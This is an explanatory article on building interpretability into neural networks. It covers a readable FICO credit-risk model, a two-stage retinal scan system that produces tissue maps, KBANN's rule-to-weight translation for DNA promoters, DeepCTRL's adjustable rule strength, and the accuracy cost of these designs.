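# Building explanations into neural networks: knowledge at the input, rewards for interpretable representations, and filters on the output

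## Three places to build an explanation into a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through a chain of simple calculations. The settings of those calculations come from training on examples rather than from a programmer, so networks can handle tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for. This also makes them hard to explain, because a large network has billions of settings, with no labels to show what each one does.

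Researchers who want to explain a neural network can study it after training, or design it so that some of its parts make sense to people from the start. They can build in an explanation at three places. Expert knowledge can shape the input, training can reward intermediate results inside the network that people can read, and a filter can restrict the output to approved cases.

### One loan application, step by step

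Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the American credit-scoring company, released about 10,000 anonymised applications to banks for loans secured against a house, as part of a public competition on explainable machine learning. Each application includes 23 facts about the applicant, called features, such as the average age of their accounts in months. The data also show whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses these data to build a readable model, but this section first describes what an ordinary network would do with them.

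A small ordinary network works in two steps. It first computes, say, ten intermediate numbers, each of them a weighted sum of all 23 features, squeezed by an S-shaped function σ into the range from 0 to 1. It then takes a weighted sum of those ten numbers and squeezes that too:

hₖ = σ(bₖ + wₖ,₁x₁ + … + wₖ,₂₃x₂₃), for k = 1 to 10

r = σ(b + α₁h₁ + … + α₁₀h₁₀)

Here the x's are the features and r is the estimated probability of default. The letters b, w and α stand for the settings, 251 in this toy case. The ten h's are the network's internal representation of the applicant, the numbers that stand for the input at that stage of processing.

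Training uses a measure of error called the loss. The usual loss is −log r for an applicant who defaulted and −log(1 − r) for one who repaid. For someone who defaulted, an estimate of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11, while an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the settings a little at a time to lower the average loss over all past applicants. The loss doesn't depend on whether a person can make sense of the h's, so each one ends up as some mixture of payment history, debt and account age that happens to predict well. Florence d'Alché-Buc, a machine-learning researcher at the engineering school Télécom Paris, told the research news site I'MTech in 2021 that a network is a composition of functions, and that even when people understand each function, the accumulation quickly becomes too complex to follow.

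### Explaining afterwards, or by construction

US banking rules require a bank to give the "principal reasons" for refusing a loan, and the Reserve Bank of India requires lenders to give the main reasons in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the awkward position of an Indian bank that uses a complex model. The bank can report the feature that mattered most in some approximation of the model, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes after the decision.

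All of these are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces to account for the behaviour of an already trained system. LIME, a widely used method, makes many small changes to the applicant's features, records how the output changes, and fits a small weighted sum to the results. SHAP credits each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Both work on almost any model, which is much of their appeal. But LIME's changes are random, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, notes that its explanations vary from one run to the next. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that when features are correlated, SHAP divides the credit among them according to the correlation, regardless of their causal contribution.

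Credit applicants face a more everyday version of the problem. Chen and colleagues quote two notices that the same person might receive from a credit agency. One describes low credit usage as good ("The lower the better"), and the other warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. A scoring formula could include both effects without contradiction, but the applicant cannot tell whether it does because the notices do not show how the two combine.

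The missing property is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, how reasonable the explanation looks to a reader. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet, 2026) gives a medical example in which a network detects cancer from irrelevant marks on the scan, the post hoc explanation highlights plausible tissue, and the clinician trusts the prediction for the wrong reason.

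Even an explanation that agrees with a network's outputs can misdescribe how the network computes them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both features in the data she discusses, a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. The resulting explanation would be "because they are black," even though the first model did not use race. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also argues that every post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be the original model.

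That last step asks too much, I.e. it treats any omission as an error.

An explanation can leave things out and still be right about what it includes, so Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An objection that is harder to answer is that post hoc methods come with no guarantee of success. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) grants that they can succeed, but standard training does nothing to ensure it, because it optimises only for prediction.

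A system is interpretable by design when its builders add readable parts before or during training and those parts help compute the output. In their April 2026 survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues require the readable component to lie on the path of computation, so that changing it directly changes the output.

The loan model of Chen and colleagues passes this test. It has the same two-step form as the ordinary network above, but they sorted the 23 features into ten groups by subject and connected each intermediate number to only one group. One number is the estimated risk of default based only on past delinquency, and another is the estimate based only on the age of the accounts. For one sample applicant, with an estimated risk of 95.2%, delinquency contributed 1.973 points to the final sum and account age contributed 1.947. Lowering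 the delinquency number by hand lowers the final risk, whereas changing the weights in a LIME explanation doesn't affect the bank's answer.

Passing the test shows that a component matters, but not that its label is right, because a component can lie on the path and still have a misleading name. To preserve performance, some designs also let information bypass the readable part through an unlabelled path called a side channel. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as interpretable, while conceding that they give up some fidelity. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, stress that neither accurate predictions nor faithful explanations establish that the world works the way the model does.

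### Inputs, internal methods, outputs

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), a group at Télécom Paris that included d'Alché-Buc, distinguish three places to build in an explanation. Designers can use knowledge to pre-process the inputs, reward the network for explainable internal methods, or use symbolic rules to filter the outputs. They describe the possible combinations as almost unlimited, and the loan model already combines the first two.

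At the input, the aim is to give the network something more meaningful or better structured than raw data. Chen and colleagues replaced each numerical feature with a set of yes-or-no questions. For the "external risk estimate", a summary score on which higher is safer, the questions are whether the applicant falls below 64, 71, 76 and 81. An algorithm chose those cut-offs from the data. The researchers supplied the knowledge that a higher score should never raise the estimated risk, by allowing only zero or positive points for falling below a cut-off. An applicant with a score of 33 falls below all four and collects 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points. Subtracting a fixed 1.094, which applies to everyone with a recorded score, gives a total of 1.799, which a loan officer can check by hand.

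Inside the network, the usual tool is an extra term in the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty for being hard to read

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the prediction loss. Rudin gives a version in which the prediction loss is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong and the penalty is the number of rules it contains. With λ at 0.01, training gives up to one percentage point of accuracy on those cases to drop one rule. D'Alché-Buc and co-workers tried something similar on small networks in 1994, with a loss that favoured correctness, consistency and completeness, the properties of a good rule book. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a later design as a game. Training pushes many small explanatory models to match the network, each near one example, and pushes the network to predict well while staying close to all of them. Chen and colleagues more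 directly trained each of the ten intermediate numbers as a small predictor of default, which gives each number a meaning.

An output filter leaves the network's internals unchanged. The bank could let an ordinary network score every applicant and then block any approval above its credit committee's debt limit. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a stricter arrangement from air combat, in which the system may choose only from a pre-approved dictionary of rules. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) describes the underlying system, ALPHA, which flies simulated fighter aircraft using if-then rules over graded categories such as "far away". ALPHA is not a neural network, so it illustrates a closed list of rules but is not evidence about filtering a network.

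Each strategy answers a different question that a refused applicant might ask. From work on the inputs, she can learn that the network was given her risk score as a position among four cut-offs, but not how much that position counted. With readable internals, she can see how the network computed the answer, down to the points for delinquency. With a filter, she can see what the system is allowed to do. If the debt limit blocked her loan, she has a complete and exact reason, but if her application passed the filter and was refused because of the network's score, the filter doesn't explain the refusal.

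### What a readable design can cost

D'Alché-Buc told I'MTech that explainability by design was not yet widespread because it is "costly and impacts the performance of the algorithm". She added that when people need to explain an existing algorithm, they generally dissect it.

In 2018, Rudin called the idea that accuracy and interpretability must trade off a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, and wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) links the claim to problems with noisy outcomes, such as credit scoring, and accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language.

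The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since d'Alché-Buc was talking about neural networks and Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of figures. Settling it for any particular system takes a measure. Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost, and several of them, such as exposed trade secrets, stored decision logs and slower product launches, fall on the organisation and not on the quality of the predictions. Performance cost is the narrower notion: what a system loses against a comparable unrestricted one. The loss can take several forms:

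- Accuracy, meaning more wrong answers on cases kept out of training.
- Computing power, whether in training or in each use. Rudin concedes that restricted models generally pose harder optimisation problems.
- Data, when the restricted system needs more examples to do equally well.
- Labels, when people have to annotate examples with more than the right answer. A network that predicts through named concepts often needs this.
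- Coverage, meaning cases that the system no longer handles. Beaudouin and colleagues mention "safety cages", which detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a procedure that does without the network.

Small losses in performance can matter. Beaudouin and colleagues report that banks cite explainability as one reason for not adopting better tools for detecting criminal money, in a field where authorities seize less than 1% of criminal transfers.

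Whether accuracy is "comparable" in that definition depends on which network the readable model is compared with, as the loan data show. In ten rounds of testing on held-out applicants, the readable model of Chen and colleagues, who include Rudin, classified 73.8% correctly on average. An ordinary two-layer network with the same kind of squeezing function and the same yes-or-no inputs reached 73.1%. Each figure varied by about two percentage points between rounds, so readability does not seem to have measurably reduced accuracy here. The same ordinary network reached 68.4% on the original features. The readable model's average is 5.4 points higher than that, but 4.7 of those points come from the change of inputs, which an unreadable network can use just as well.

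## Turning eye scans into tissue maps before diagnosis

The yes-or-no questions in the loan model rearrange facts that already have names. A medical scan contains only brightness values, so something has to identify what each part of the image shows before a network can work from named facts.

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind for eye scans. The team came from Moorfields Eye Hospital and DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns. Their first network turns a scan into a map of tissue types that eye specialists chose. A second network receives only this map and recommends how soon the patient should have an appointment.

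The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which works like ultrasound but uses near-infrared light. Each scan covers a 6 by 6 by 2.3 millimetre block of tissue around the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. The main scanner in the study, made by Topcon, records this block as 128 slices, or about 58 million brightness values.

Two scans can differ because the patients have different diseases or because the scanners render the same tissue differently. A single network has to learn both kinds of variation together. De Fauw and colleagues split the task between two networks, the first handling differences between scanners and the second handling differences between diseases.

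### From scan to map to referral

The specialists' knowledge enters the system as a set of 15 labels. Some name normal anatomy, some name signs of disease such as fluid inside or beneath the retina, and three mark faults in the image, such as the gap left by a blink. The second network has to learn from examples what a pool of fluid means for the patient, because the labels come with no rules about this.

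Ophthalmologists drew these labels by hand on 877 scans, and a senior colleague reviewed and edited the drawings. The ophthalmologists labelled about three slices per scan, picking the ones that best showed the disease, so the total work equalled labelling about 21 complete scans. The first network takes nine neighbouring slices and gives a probability for each of the 15 labels at every point in the middle slice. Its loss is essentially the one from the loan example, averaged over the points.

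The second network needed far more examples than the first, but each label took much less work to produce. De Fauw and colleagues ran 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients through the first network and trained the second on the resulting maps. The labels came from an automated search of hospital notes and a review of the scans by ophthalmologists and optometrists.

This network has 14 outputs. Four are the possible referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. Urgent cases are those with abnormal blood vessels growing beneath the retina, which can destroy sight quickly. The other ten outputs indicate whether the eye is normal and which of nine conditions it has. For two of those conditions, including small deposits called drusen, the researchers eventually chose a simpler method, taking the score directly from the volume of that tissue on the map.

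Some regions of a scan are ambiguous even to an expert. The researchers therefore trained five versions of each network, with different random starting settings and the examples in a different order. Each scan produces five maps, each of the five second-stage networks processes every map, and the system averages the 25 results:

P(referral) = (1/25) × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(referral), for maps i = 1 to 5 and second-stage networks j = 1 to 5

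### Accuracy, and what the map cost

The main test used 997 new patients. Graders established the right referral for each by reading the full clinical record, including what doctors learned after the first visit. Four retina specialists and four optometrists from Moorfields also judged every case, first from the scan alone and later with a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes.

The system chose the wrong referral for 55 patients, an error rate of 5.5%. With only the scan, the two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six did significantly worse. When the specialists also had the photograph and notes, five of the eight came close to the system's performance. The system did not refer any urgent patient for observation only. These 2018 results come from stored scans from one hospital group, and De Fauw and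 colleagues presented a randomised trial as the next step.

The researchers also trained a network directly on raw scans, without tissue maps. It had almost the same design as the second-stage network and learned from the same 14,884 cases. Both systems had an error rate of 5.5%, so using the maps caused no measured loss of accuracy.

I would put slightly less weight on that zero than the matching figures invite.

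With 997 patients, an expert's error rate differed significantly from the system's only if it was below 3.9% or above 7.3%, so the test could have missed a real difference of about one percentage point. The raw-scan network also used training settings from the network designed for maps and averaged 5 results rather than the full system's 25, both of which may have reduced its accuracy. A large loss of accuracy from using maps still looks unlikely.

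The result also weakens one argument for the design. De Fauw and colleagues wrote that networks working directly from images typically need millions of labelled scans, but their own network of this kind matched the two-stage system with fewer than 15,000. On the original scanner, the hand-drawn maps did not improve accuracy or reduce the number of diagnostic labels needed.

The tissue maps took specialists' time, because ophthalmologists had to label slices from 1,101 Topcon scans, including those set aside for choosing the networks' settings. Wilson, Chopra and colleagues (2021), in *Validation and Clinical Applicability of Whole-Volume Automated Segmentation of Optical Coherence Tomography*, describe measuring tissue volumes by hand as infeasible because of the time it takes, which is why labelling only a few slices per scan mattered so much. The maps also require more computing, since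 a new scan needs five map-making runs and 25 runs of the second stage, compared with five runs in total for the raw-scan version.

### Changing the scanner

The researchers saw the benefit when they switched to a scanner from the German company Heidelberg Engineering, whose images have higher contrast. The unmodified system got 46.6% of referrals wrong for the 116 patients scanned with it. The first network had labelled the unfamiliar structures as extra layers of retina.

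Ophthalmologists then labelled 527 slices from 152 of the new scans, and the researchers retrained the first network on scans from both machines, leaving the second network unchanged. The error rate fell from 46.6% to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. Five retina specialists who also had the notes and photographs had error rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. With so few patients, the system's true error rate could easily be twice as high, but the fall is far too large to be chance. It shows that what the second network had learned about disease carried over to the new scans. In a smaller trial on 61 scans from a third manufacturer, six newly labelled scans cut the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

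De Fauw and colleagues tested the rival raw-scan network only on the original scanner, so their study doesn't show how much its performance would have dropped on the new one, or how well it would have recovered after training on 152 new scans with known referrals. The experiment shows that the map makes a change of scanner manageable, but not that using the map takes the least effort.

The map also depends partly on the scanner. The second network can stay unchanged only if somebody first trains the map-making network to handle the new images. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025), a more recent method that labels tissue in OCT scans, did better than its rivals on scanners from unfamiliar manufacturers. But when its training data came from a single manufacturer, its labels for diseased tissue scored only 0.45 for overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

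### What a clinician can check

A clinician using the system's viewer can scroll through the scan beside its map, see how thick each of ten tissue types is across the retina, and read their volumes. The viewer also shows all five maps, which match where the image is clear and differ where it is ambiguous, so the clinician can see which areas are uncertain and compare the possible interpretations. Even with full information, the eight experts all agreed on only 63.5% of the test cases.

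In one case, an 84-year-old man had lost patches of retinal tissue to age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. The correct referral was routine, but the system suggested an urgent one because of possible abnormal vessels. The map showed bright material beneath the retina, which De Fauw and colleagues read as a sign of earlier vessel growth. A clinician could look at that material and judge whether it justified an urgent referral. In another case, a weak signal in one area led some of the first-stage networks to mark a hole in the macula that wasn't there. A specialist can catch this error by comparing the map with the scan.

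The map also meets the test from the previous section, because the second network computes its output from the map and has no other information about the patient. The researchers trained the first network only to match the specialists' drawings, never to predict referrals, so training did not reward it for encoding hints about the diagnosis in the tissue labels.

How the second network gets from the map to a referral remains opaque. The network is large, and the viewer doesn't show how much a given pool of fluid affected the referral, or whether its size mattered more than its position. For the 84-year-old man, the bright material is a plausible reason for the urgent referral, but the researchers inferred that link. One way to check it would be to erase the material from the map and run the second network again, but De Fauw and colleagues report no such experiment. The drusen score is the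 exception, because its explanation is the measured volume.

### What the map leaves out

The tissue map gives each point one label and loses any detail the labels don't cover. It puts all the healthy layers of the retina into a single class, so the second network cannot detect one layer thinning while its neighbours stay the same. Changes in layer thickness are central to diagnosing glaucoma, and De Fauw and colleagues suggested adding more labels or continuous measurements for such uses.

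*The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* compared networks that classified OCT images with and without a labelling step, and found that labelling may improve accuracy. Marking the boundaries between layers worked better than replacing each layer with a flat colour, which removed the detail inside it.

Some of the same researchers later used the raw scan alongside the tissue map. In *Using AI to predict retinal disease progression*, Yim, Chopra and colleagues (2020) tried to predict whether an eye would develop the severe form of AMD within six months. They ran one network on the map and another on the scan, then combined the two predictions, so that the system could pick up "other subtle changes" that the map might lack. The raw scan is a side channel, as described in the previous section. A clinician can still watch drusen grow on the map from visit to visit, but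 part of the risk score now comes from features of the raw scan that nobody has named.

### Retinal models trained without a map

Most recent work on retinal images uses foundation models, large networks that first learn from unlabelled images and then adapt to particular tasks with fewer labels. A common method, which needs no tissue drawings, hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing parts.

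In *OphMAE*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 183,875 pairs of OCT images, each made up of a three-dimensional scan and a flat view of the same retina. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The model reached 96.9% for AMD, and 95.7% with only 500 labelled examples. It also detected diabetes from the eye scan with an AUC of 76.1%, though nobody would know what tissue labels to draw for that task.

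In *Full end-to-end diagnostic workflow automation of 3D OCT*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2018 system for depending on explicit tissue labels. Their own system, FOCUS, classifies individual slices and combines the results into a diagnosis for the patient. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 93.49%, against 91.35% for clinicians. At four outside centres using a range of scanners, it scored between 90.22% and 95.24%.

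These figures can't be compared directly with the 5.5% error rate, because the patients, diseases and measures all differ. But like the 2018 comparison, they are evidence that a network can diagnose retinal disease well without a human-defined map. Pre-training may not be essential either. In *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation* (2025), conventional networks largely matched a leading foundation model on eye diseases when they had plenty of labelled data.

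Models without a tissue map still have trouble when the equipment changes. *From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) tested a foundation model on ordinary photographs of the retina rather than OCT scans. Tang kept the model fixed, trained simple classifiers on its output for Canon images, and then tested them on Nikon images. The AUC for detecting bleeding fell from 0.804 to 0.569, close to guessing. For AMD it fell from 0.976 to 0.909, and for diabetic eye disease it didn't fall at all. The Nikon images were more often of poor quality, so the camera may not be the only cause.

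Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had more success with OCT in *OCTCube-M*. They pre-trained a model only on Heidelberg scans, and after further training it beat an earlier foundation model on scans from two other manufacturers. That further training used examples with known diagnoses, whereas De Fauw and colleagues retrained for a new scanner using only tissue drawings. Which approach is more practical depends on whether a hospital can more easily supply recorded diagnoses or specialists' time.

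The larger difference is in the explanation. Liu and colleagues explain a prediction with heatmaps, produced after training, of the image regions that most influenced it. For two patients with AMD whom the earlier model had missed, the heatmaps highlighted drusen. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, specialists rated several heatmap methods by how clinically plausible the results looked, not by how accurately they showed what the network relied on. If a heatmap highlights the wrong tissue, the clinician can't tell whether the network relied on that tissue or the heatmap misdescribes the network. An error on the tissue map, by contrast, is an error in the input the second network receives.

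## Writing expert rules into a network: KBANN and DeepCTRL

The eye specialists supplied names for tissues but no rules for diagnosis. In some fields, experts have already written such rules, and a designer can put them into a network before or during training. Researchers call this symbolic knowledge injection.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes three ways to build expert rules into a network: arranging its connections to mirror the rules, adding a penalty to the loss for breaking them, or converting the knowledge into numbers for the network to train on. The tissue map was pre-processing in the strict sense, because it changed the data that the diagnosing network received. One of the methods in *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) comes close to that, because it checks each case against some rules and adds the results to the case's features. KBANN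 and DeepCTRL leave the data unchanged. KBANN writes rules into the connections, starting with those from the input, and DeepCTRL puts them into the loss.

### Turning a rule into weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe their method, KBANN, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. KBANN turns a set of if-then rules into a network that gives the same answers as the rules, then trains that network on examples.

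Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, which computes a number between 0 and 1 in the same way as the h's in the loan example. A condition that must be true gets a connection with a weight of 4, and a condition that must be false gets −4. (Towell and Shavlik settled on 4 because it worked well in practice.) The unit's threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. For the rule "C if A and not B", P is 1 and the threshold is 2:

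C = σ(4A − 4B − 2)

The four possible inputs give these results:

| A | B | Weighted sum minus threshold | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |

Only A without B puts C above one half, as the rule requires.

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit. Suppose conditions 1, 2 and 3 together prove the conclusion, and so do conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If one unit received all seven connections, any threshold low enough for conditions 1, 2 and 3 to activate it would also let conditions 1, 3 and 4 activate it, although they satisfy neither rule. Another unit, with a threshold of 2, receives the outputs of the rule units and activates when at least one rule is satisfied.

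At this stage every unit has a name and a known meaning. KBANN then adds connections with weights close to zero, including some from input features that the rules don't use. These connections let the network learn what the experts left out.

### Finding where a gene begins

Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990), in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. They used 53 promoters from the bacterium *E. coli* and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. Their rules, taken from the biological literature, required a promoter to have certain patterns about 10 and 35 letters before the gene starts, such as TATAAT and TTGACA, along with a "conformation" pattern related to the twist of the DNA.

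The rules are so strict that they reject all 106 sequences, and they are wrong on 53 of them. The notes to the public dataset, *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1987), list the errors of systems that trained on 105 sequences and classified the one left out. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network made 8, and a method that a biologist had refined by hand made 12.

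Four sequences is a small margin, and better evidence comes from later tests in which Towell and Shavlik varied the amount of training data. With very few examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, and with 80 examples it was about 4 points lower. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its 80-example error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

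With enough data, the advantage can reverse. Towell and Shavlik also tried KBANN on splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA when it makes a protein. This task had sparser rules and 3,190 examples. With the largest training set, KBANN's error rate was two percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. They suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from reaching a better solution that differed a lot from the rules.

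An ablation kept KBANN's pattern of connections but replaced the weights from the rules with random ones. That network did no better than an ordinary one, so the pattern alone doesn't explain the gain on promoters. With corrupted rules, KBANN stayed ahead of the ordinary network even when there was one spurious condition for every two real ones, but it fell behind when 30% of the conditions were the wrong way round.

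### Why training blurs the rules

Training changes all the weights, including those that started near zero. A unit that initially detected "TATAAT" at one position can therefore come to respond to a mixture of letters in several places. The trained promoter network has about 3,000 connections, and Towell and Shavlik admit that "the concepts KBANN learns are incomprehensible to humans". KBANN lets a designer lock chosen rules so that training can't alter them. Penalizing weights for moving away from their starting values could also help, but Towell and Shavlik didn't do this in these experiments.

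To read the trained network, Towell and Shavlik had to turn it back into rules. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), they sorted each unit's connections into groups with similar weights, replaced each weight with its group's average, and dropped the groups that made no difference. They then retrained the thresholds and wrote out what remained as rules.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) gives an example of a unit with seven connections. After averaging, those from A, C and F have a weight of 6.1, the other four have a weight of 1.1, and the threshold is 10.9. The four small weights add up to 4.4 at most. Adding one large weight brings the total to 10.5, still below the threshold, while two large weights alone reach 12.2. The small weights therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and its rule is "at least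 two of A, C and F".

The extracted rules are a post hoc explanation, and they are more faithful to the network on some examples than on others. On the splice-junction training examples, they gave the same answer as the network 93% of the time, but only 31% of the time when the network was wrong, which is when people are most likely to want an explanation.

One solution is to replace the network with the extracted rules. The rules classified new sequences about as accurately as the network did, and they would explain each answer exactly because they would be what produced it.

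For promoters, a small change to the original rules accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The extracted rules ignored conformation and accepted partial matches. Ortega (1995), in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, made both changes directly, allowing two mismatched letters in each pattern, and classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly. Ortega used all 106 sequences to find the best number of mismatches, but a version that chose the number from 85 training sequences still classified 92.5% of unseen sequences correctly, the same accuracy KBANN reached with 80 training sequences. Ortega knew which changes to try partly because of KBANN, so the network's lasting contribution here may have been a better set of rules.

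### A dial for the strength of a rule

Some rules hold only in some cases, and a designer may not know beforehand how strongly to enforce them. With an ordinary penalty in the loss, the penalty's weight λ is fixed before training, so trying another value means retraining the network.

Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, designed a method called DeepCTRL at Google that lets the user change the strength of a rule after training. The network has two encoders, smaller networks that each turn the same input into a list of numbers. DeepCTRL multiplies the rule encoder's list, zᵣ, by a number α and the data encoder's list, z_d, by 1 − α, and joins the results end to end:

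z = [α zᵣ , (1 − α) z_d]

A third network, the decision block, computes the prediction from z. The loss uses the same α:

loss = α × rule loss + (1 − α) × ρ × prediction loss

The rule loss measures how badly the prediction breaks the rule. The number ρ is the rule loss divided by the prediction loss before training, and it puts the two losses on the same scale. When α is close to 1, the prediction depends mostly on the rule encoder and training mostly reduces the rule loss, so the rule encoder learns to follow the rule. When α is close to 0, the prediction depends mostly on the data encoder and training mostly reduces the prediction loss, so the data encoder learns to fit the data.

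During training, DeepCTRL draws a new random α for each batch of examples, so that the decision block learns to work at any setting. The draws usually come from the Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts about four in five of them within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Seo and colleagues found that spreading the draws evenly gave worse results. After training, the user can adjust α.

### Rules that compare two cases

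Training calculates how a small change in each of the network's settings would change the loss, so the rule loss has to respond smoothly to such changes. Such a loss is easy to write for a rule like "the predicted energy must not exceed the current energy", because it can be the size of the excess.

It is harder for "raising the price never raises sales", because no single sales forecast can break that rule. This is a monotonic rule, one in which more of X never lowers Y, or never raises it. DeepCTRL makes a copy of the input with a slightly higher price, runs both versions through the network, and compares the forecasts:

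rule loss = max(0, forecast at the higher price − forecast at the original price)

If the forecast rises from 100 units to 103, the rule loss is 3, and if it drops to 98, the rule loss is 0. The method also handles cut-offs, such as "the risk is higher when blood pressure is above 140", by computing the rule loss only for pairs in which the original is below the cut-off and the altered copy is above it. Training requires more computation because each example goes through the network twice.

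The loan model's points guaranteed a monotonic rule, meaning that a better score never raises the estimated risk. DeepCTRL only discourages rule violations, so someone has to measure how often they still happen.

### Where obeying the rule helped and where it hurt

The physics experiment used simulations of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. The network predicted the angles and speeds a tenth of a second ahead. Because of friction, the pendulum's energy can only fall.

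DeepCTRL made smaller errors than a network trained without the rule at every value of α. Its test error was lowest at α = 0.4, where about 60% of its predictions obeyed the rule. Above that, more predictions obeyed the rule but accuracy fell. This happened even though the rule is a law of physics, because a prediction can show the pendulum losing energy, as the rule requires, and still put it in the wrong place. Near α = 1, training puts little weight on predicting the right position.

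Seo and colleagues also looked for settings at which more than 90% of predictions satisfied the rule on a separate set of data. On the test data, 80.2% of DeepCTRL's predictions then satisfied it, compared with 71.6% for a network with a fixed λ tuned to the same target. Even with the rule weighted heavily, about one in five of DeepCTRL's predictions broke it by implying that energy came from nothing. In a blog post, Seo and Arik (2022) similarly report that raising a fixed λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the share of predictions that satisfied the rule from 0.7 to 0.9 but didn't reduce the error.

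For retail, the researchers forecast weekly sales and grouped products by the correlation between changes in price and changes in sales. The rule lowered the error for products with correlations below −0.2 and below −0.3. In the wider group below −0.1, the network without the rule had a slightly lower average error, 0.041 against 0.042.

Adjusting α was more useful when the test products differed from the training products. Seo and colleagues trained on the −0.2 group and tested on the −0.1 group. The network without the rule had an error of 0.050, and DeepCTRL had an error of 0.045 with α lowered from 0.45 to 0.3. For products whose sales tended to rise with price, the best α was 0.

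The heart-disease experiment used records of 70,000 people, half of whom had cardiovascular disease, and the rule that higher blood pressure means higher risk. The researchers called patients "usual" if they fitted the rule, with high pressure and disease or lower pressure and no disease, and trained the network on a group in which only 30% were usual. On patients with a similar mix, the rule increased the error at every setting of α, and increased it more as α rose. When they applied the same network to a group with 77% usual patients, the error fell steadily as α rose to 1. In groups with 50% and 40% usual patients, an intermediate α worked best.

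These groups are artificial, because the researchers used the diagnoses to sort the patients. A hospital would not know how many of its new patients fit the rule, and would need some known outcomes to choose α. The pendulum experiment suggests a partial solution. On earlier data, error was lowest when 60% of predictions obeyed the rule. The researchers chose the α that gave the same rate on the test data, and it also gave the lowest test error. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers for the test data, but they demonstrated it only on a rule that always holds.

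### How much injected rules change accuracy

In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of injecting rules into the first layer of a small network. They used two tasks, the splice-junction problem and predicting from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They varied the amount of training data and tried deliberately wrong rules.

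| Training data and rules | Census accuracy | Census time | DNA accuracy | DNA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data, no rules | 85.52% | 42 s | 94.37% | 38 s |
| Ample data, correct rules | 85.85% | 69 s | 94.65% | 54 s |
| Ample data, wrong rules | 84.13% | 75 s | 92.42% | 63 s |
| Little data, no rules | 83.62% | 8 s | 91.62% | 27 s |
| Little data, correct rules | 85.07% | 16 s | 93.04% | 37 s |

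With ample data, correct rules added only about 0.3 percentage points. On the DNA task that is about three sequences in a test set of roughly 950, and Garouani and colleagues give no margins of error. With little data, correct rules added about 1.4 points on both tasks. Wrong rules lowered performance by 1.4 points on the census data and almost 2 on the DNA data. Injecting rules also increased the running time in every case, by 36% to 112% when the rules were correct.

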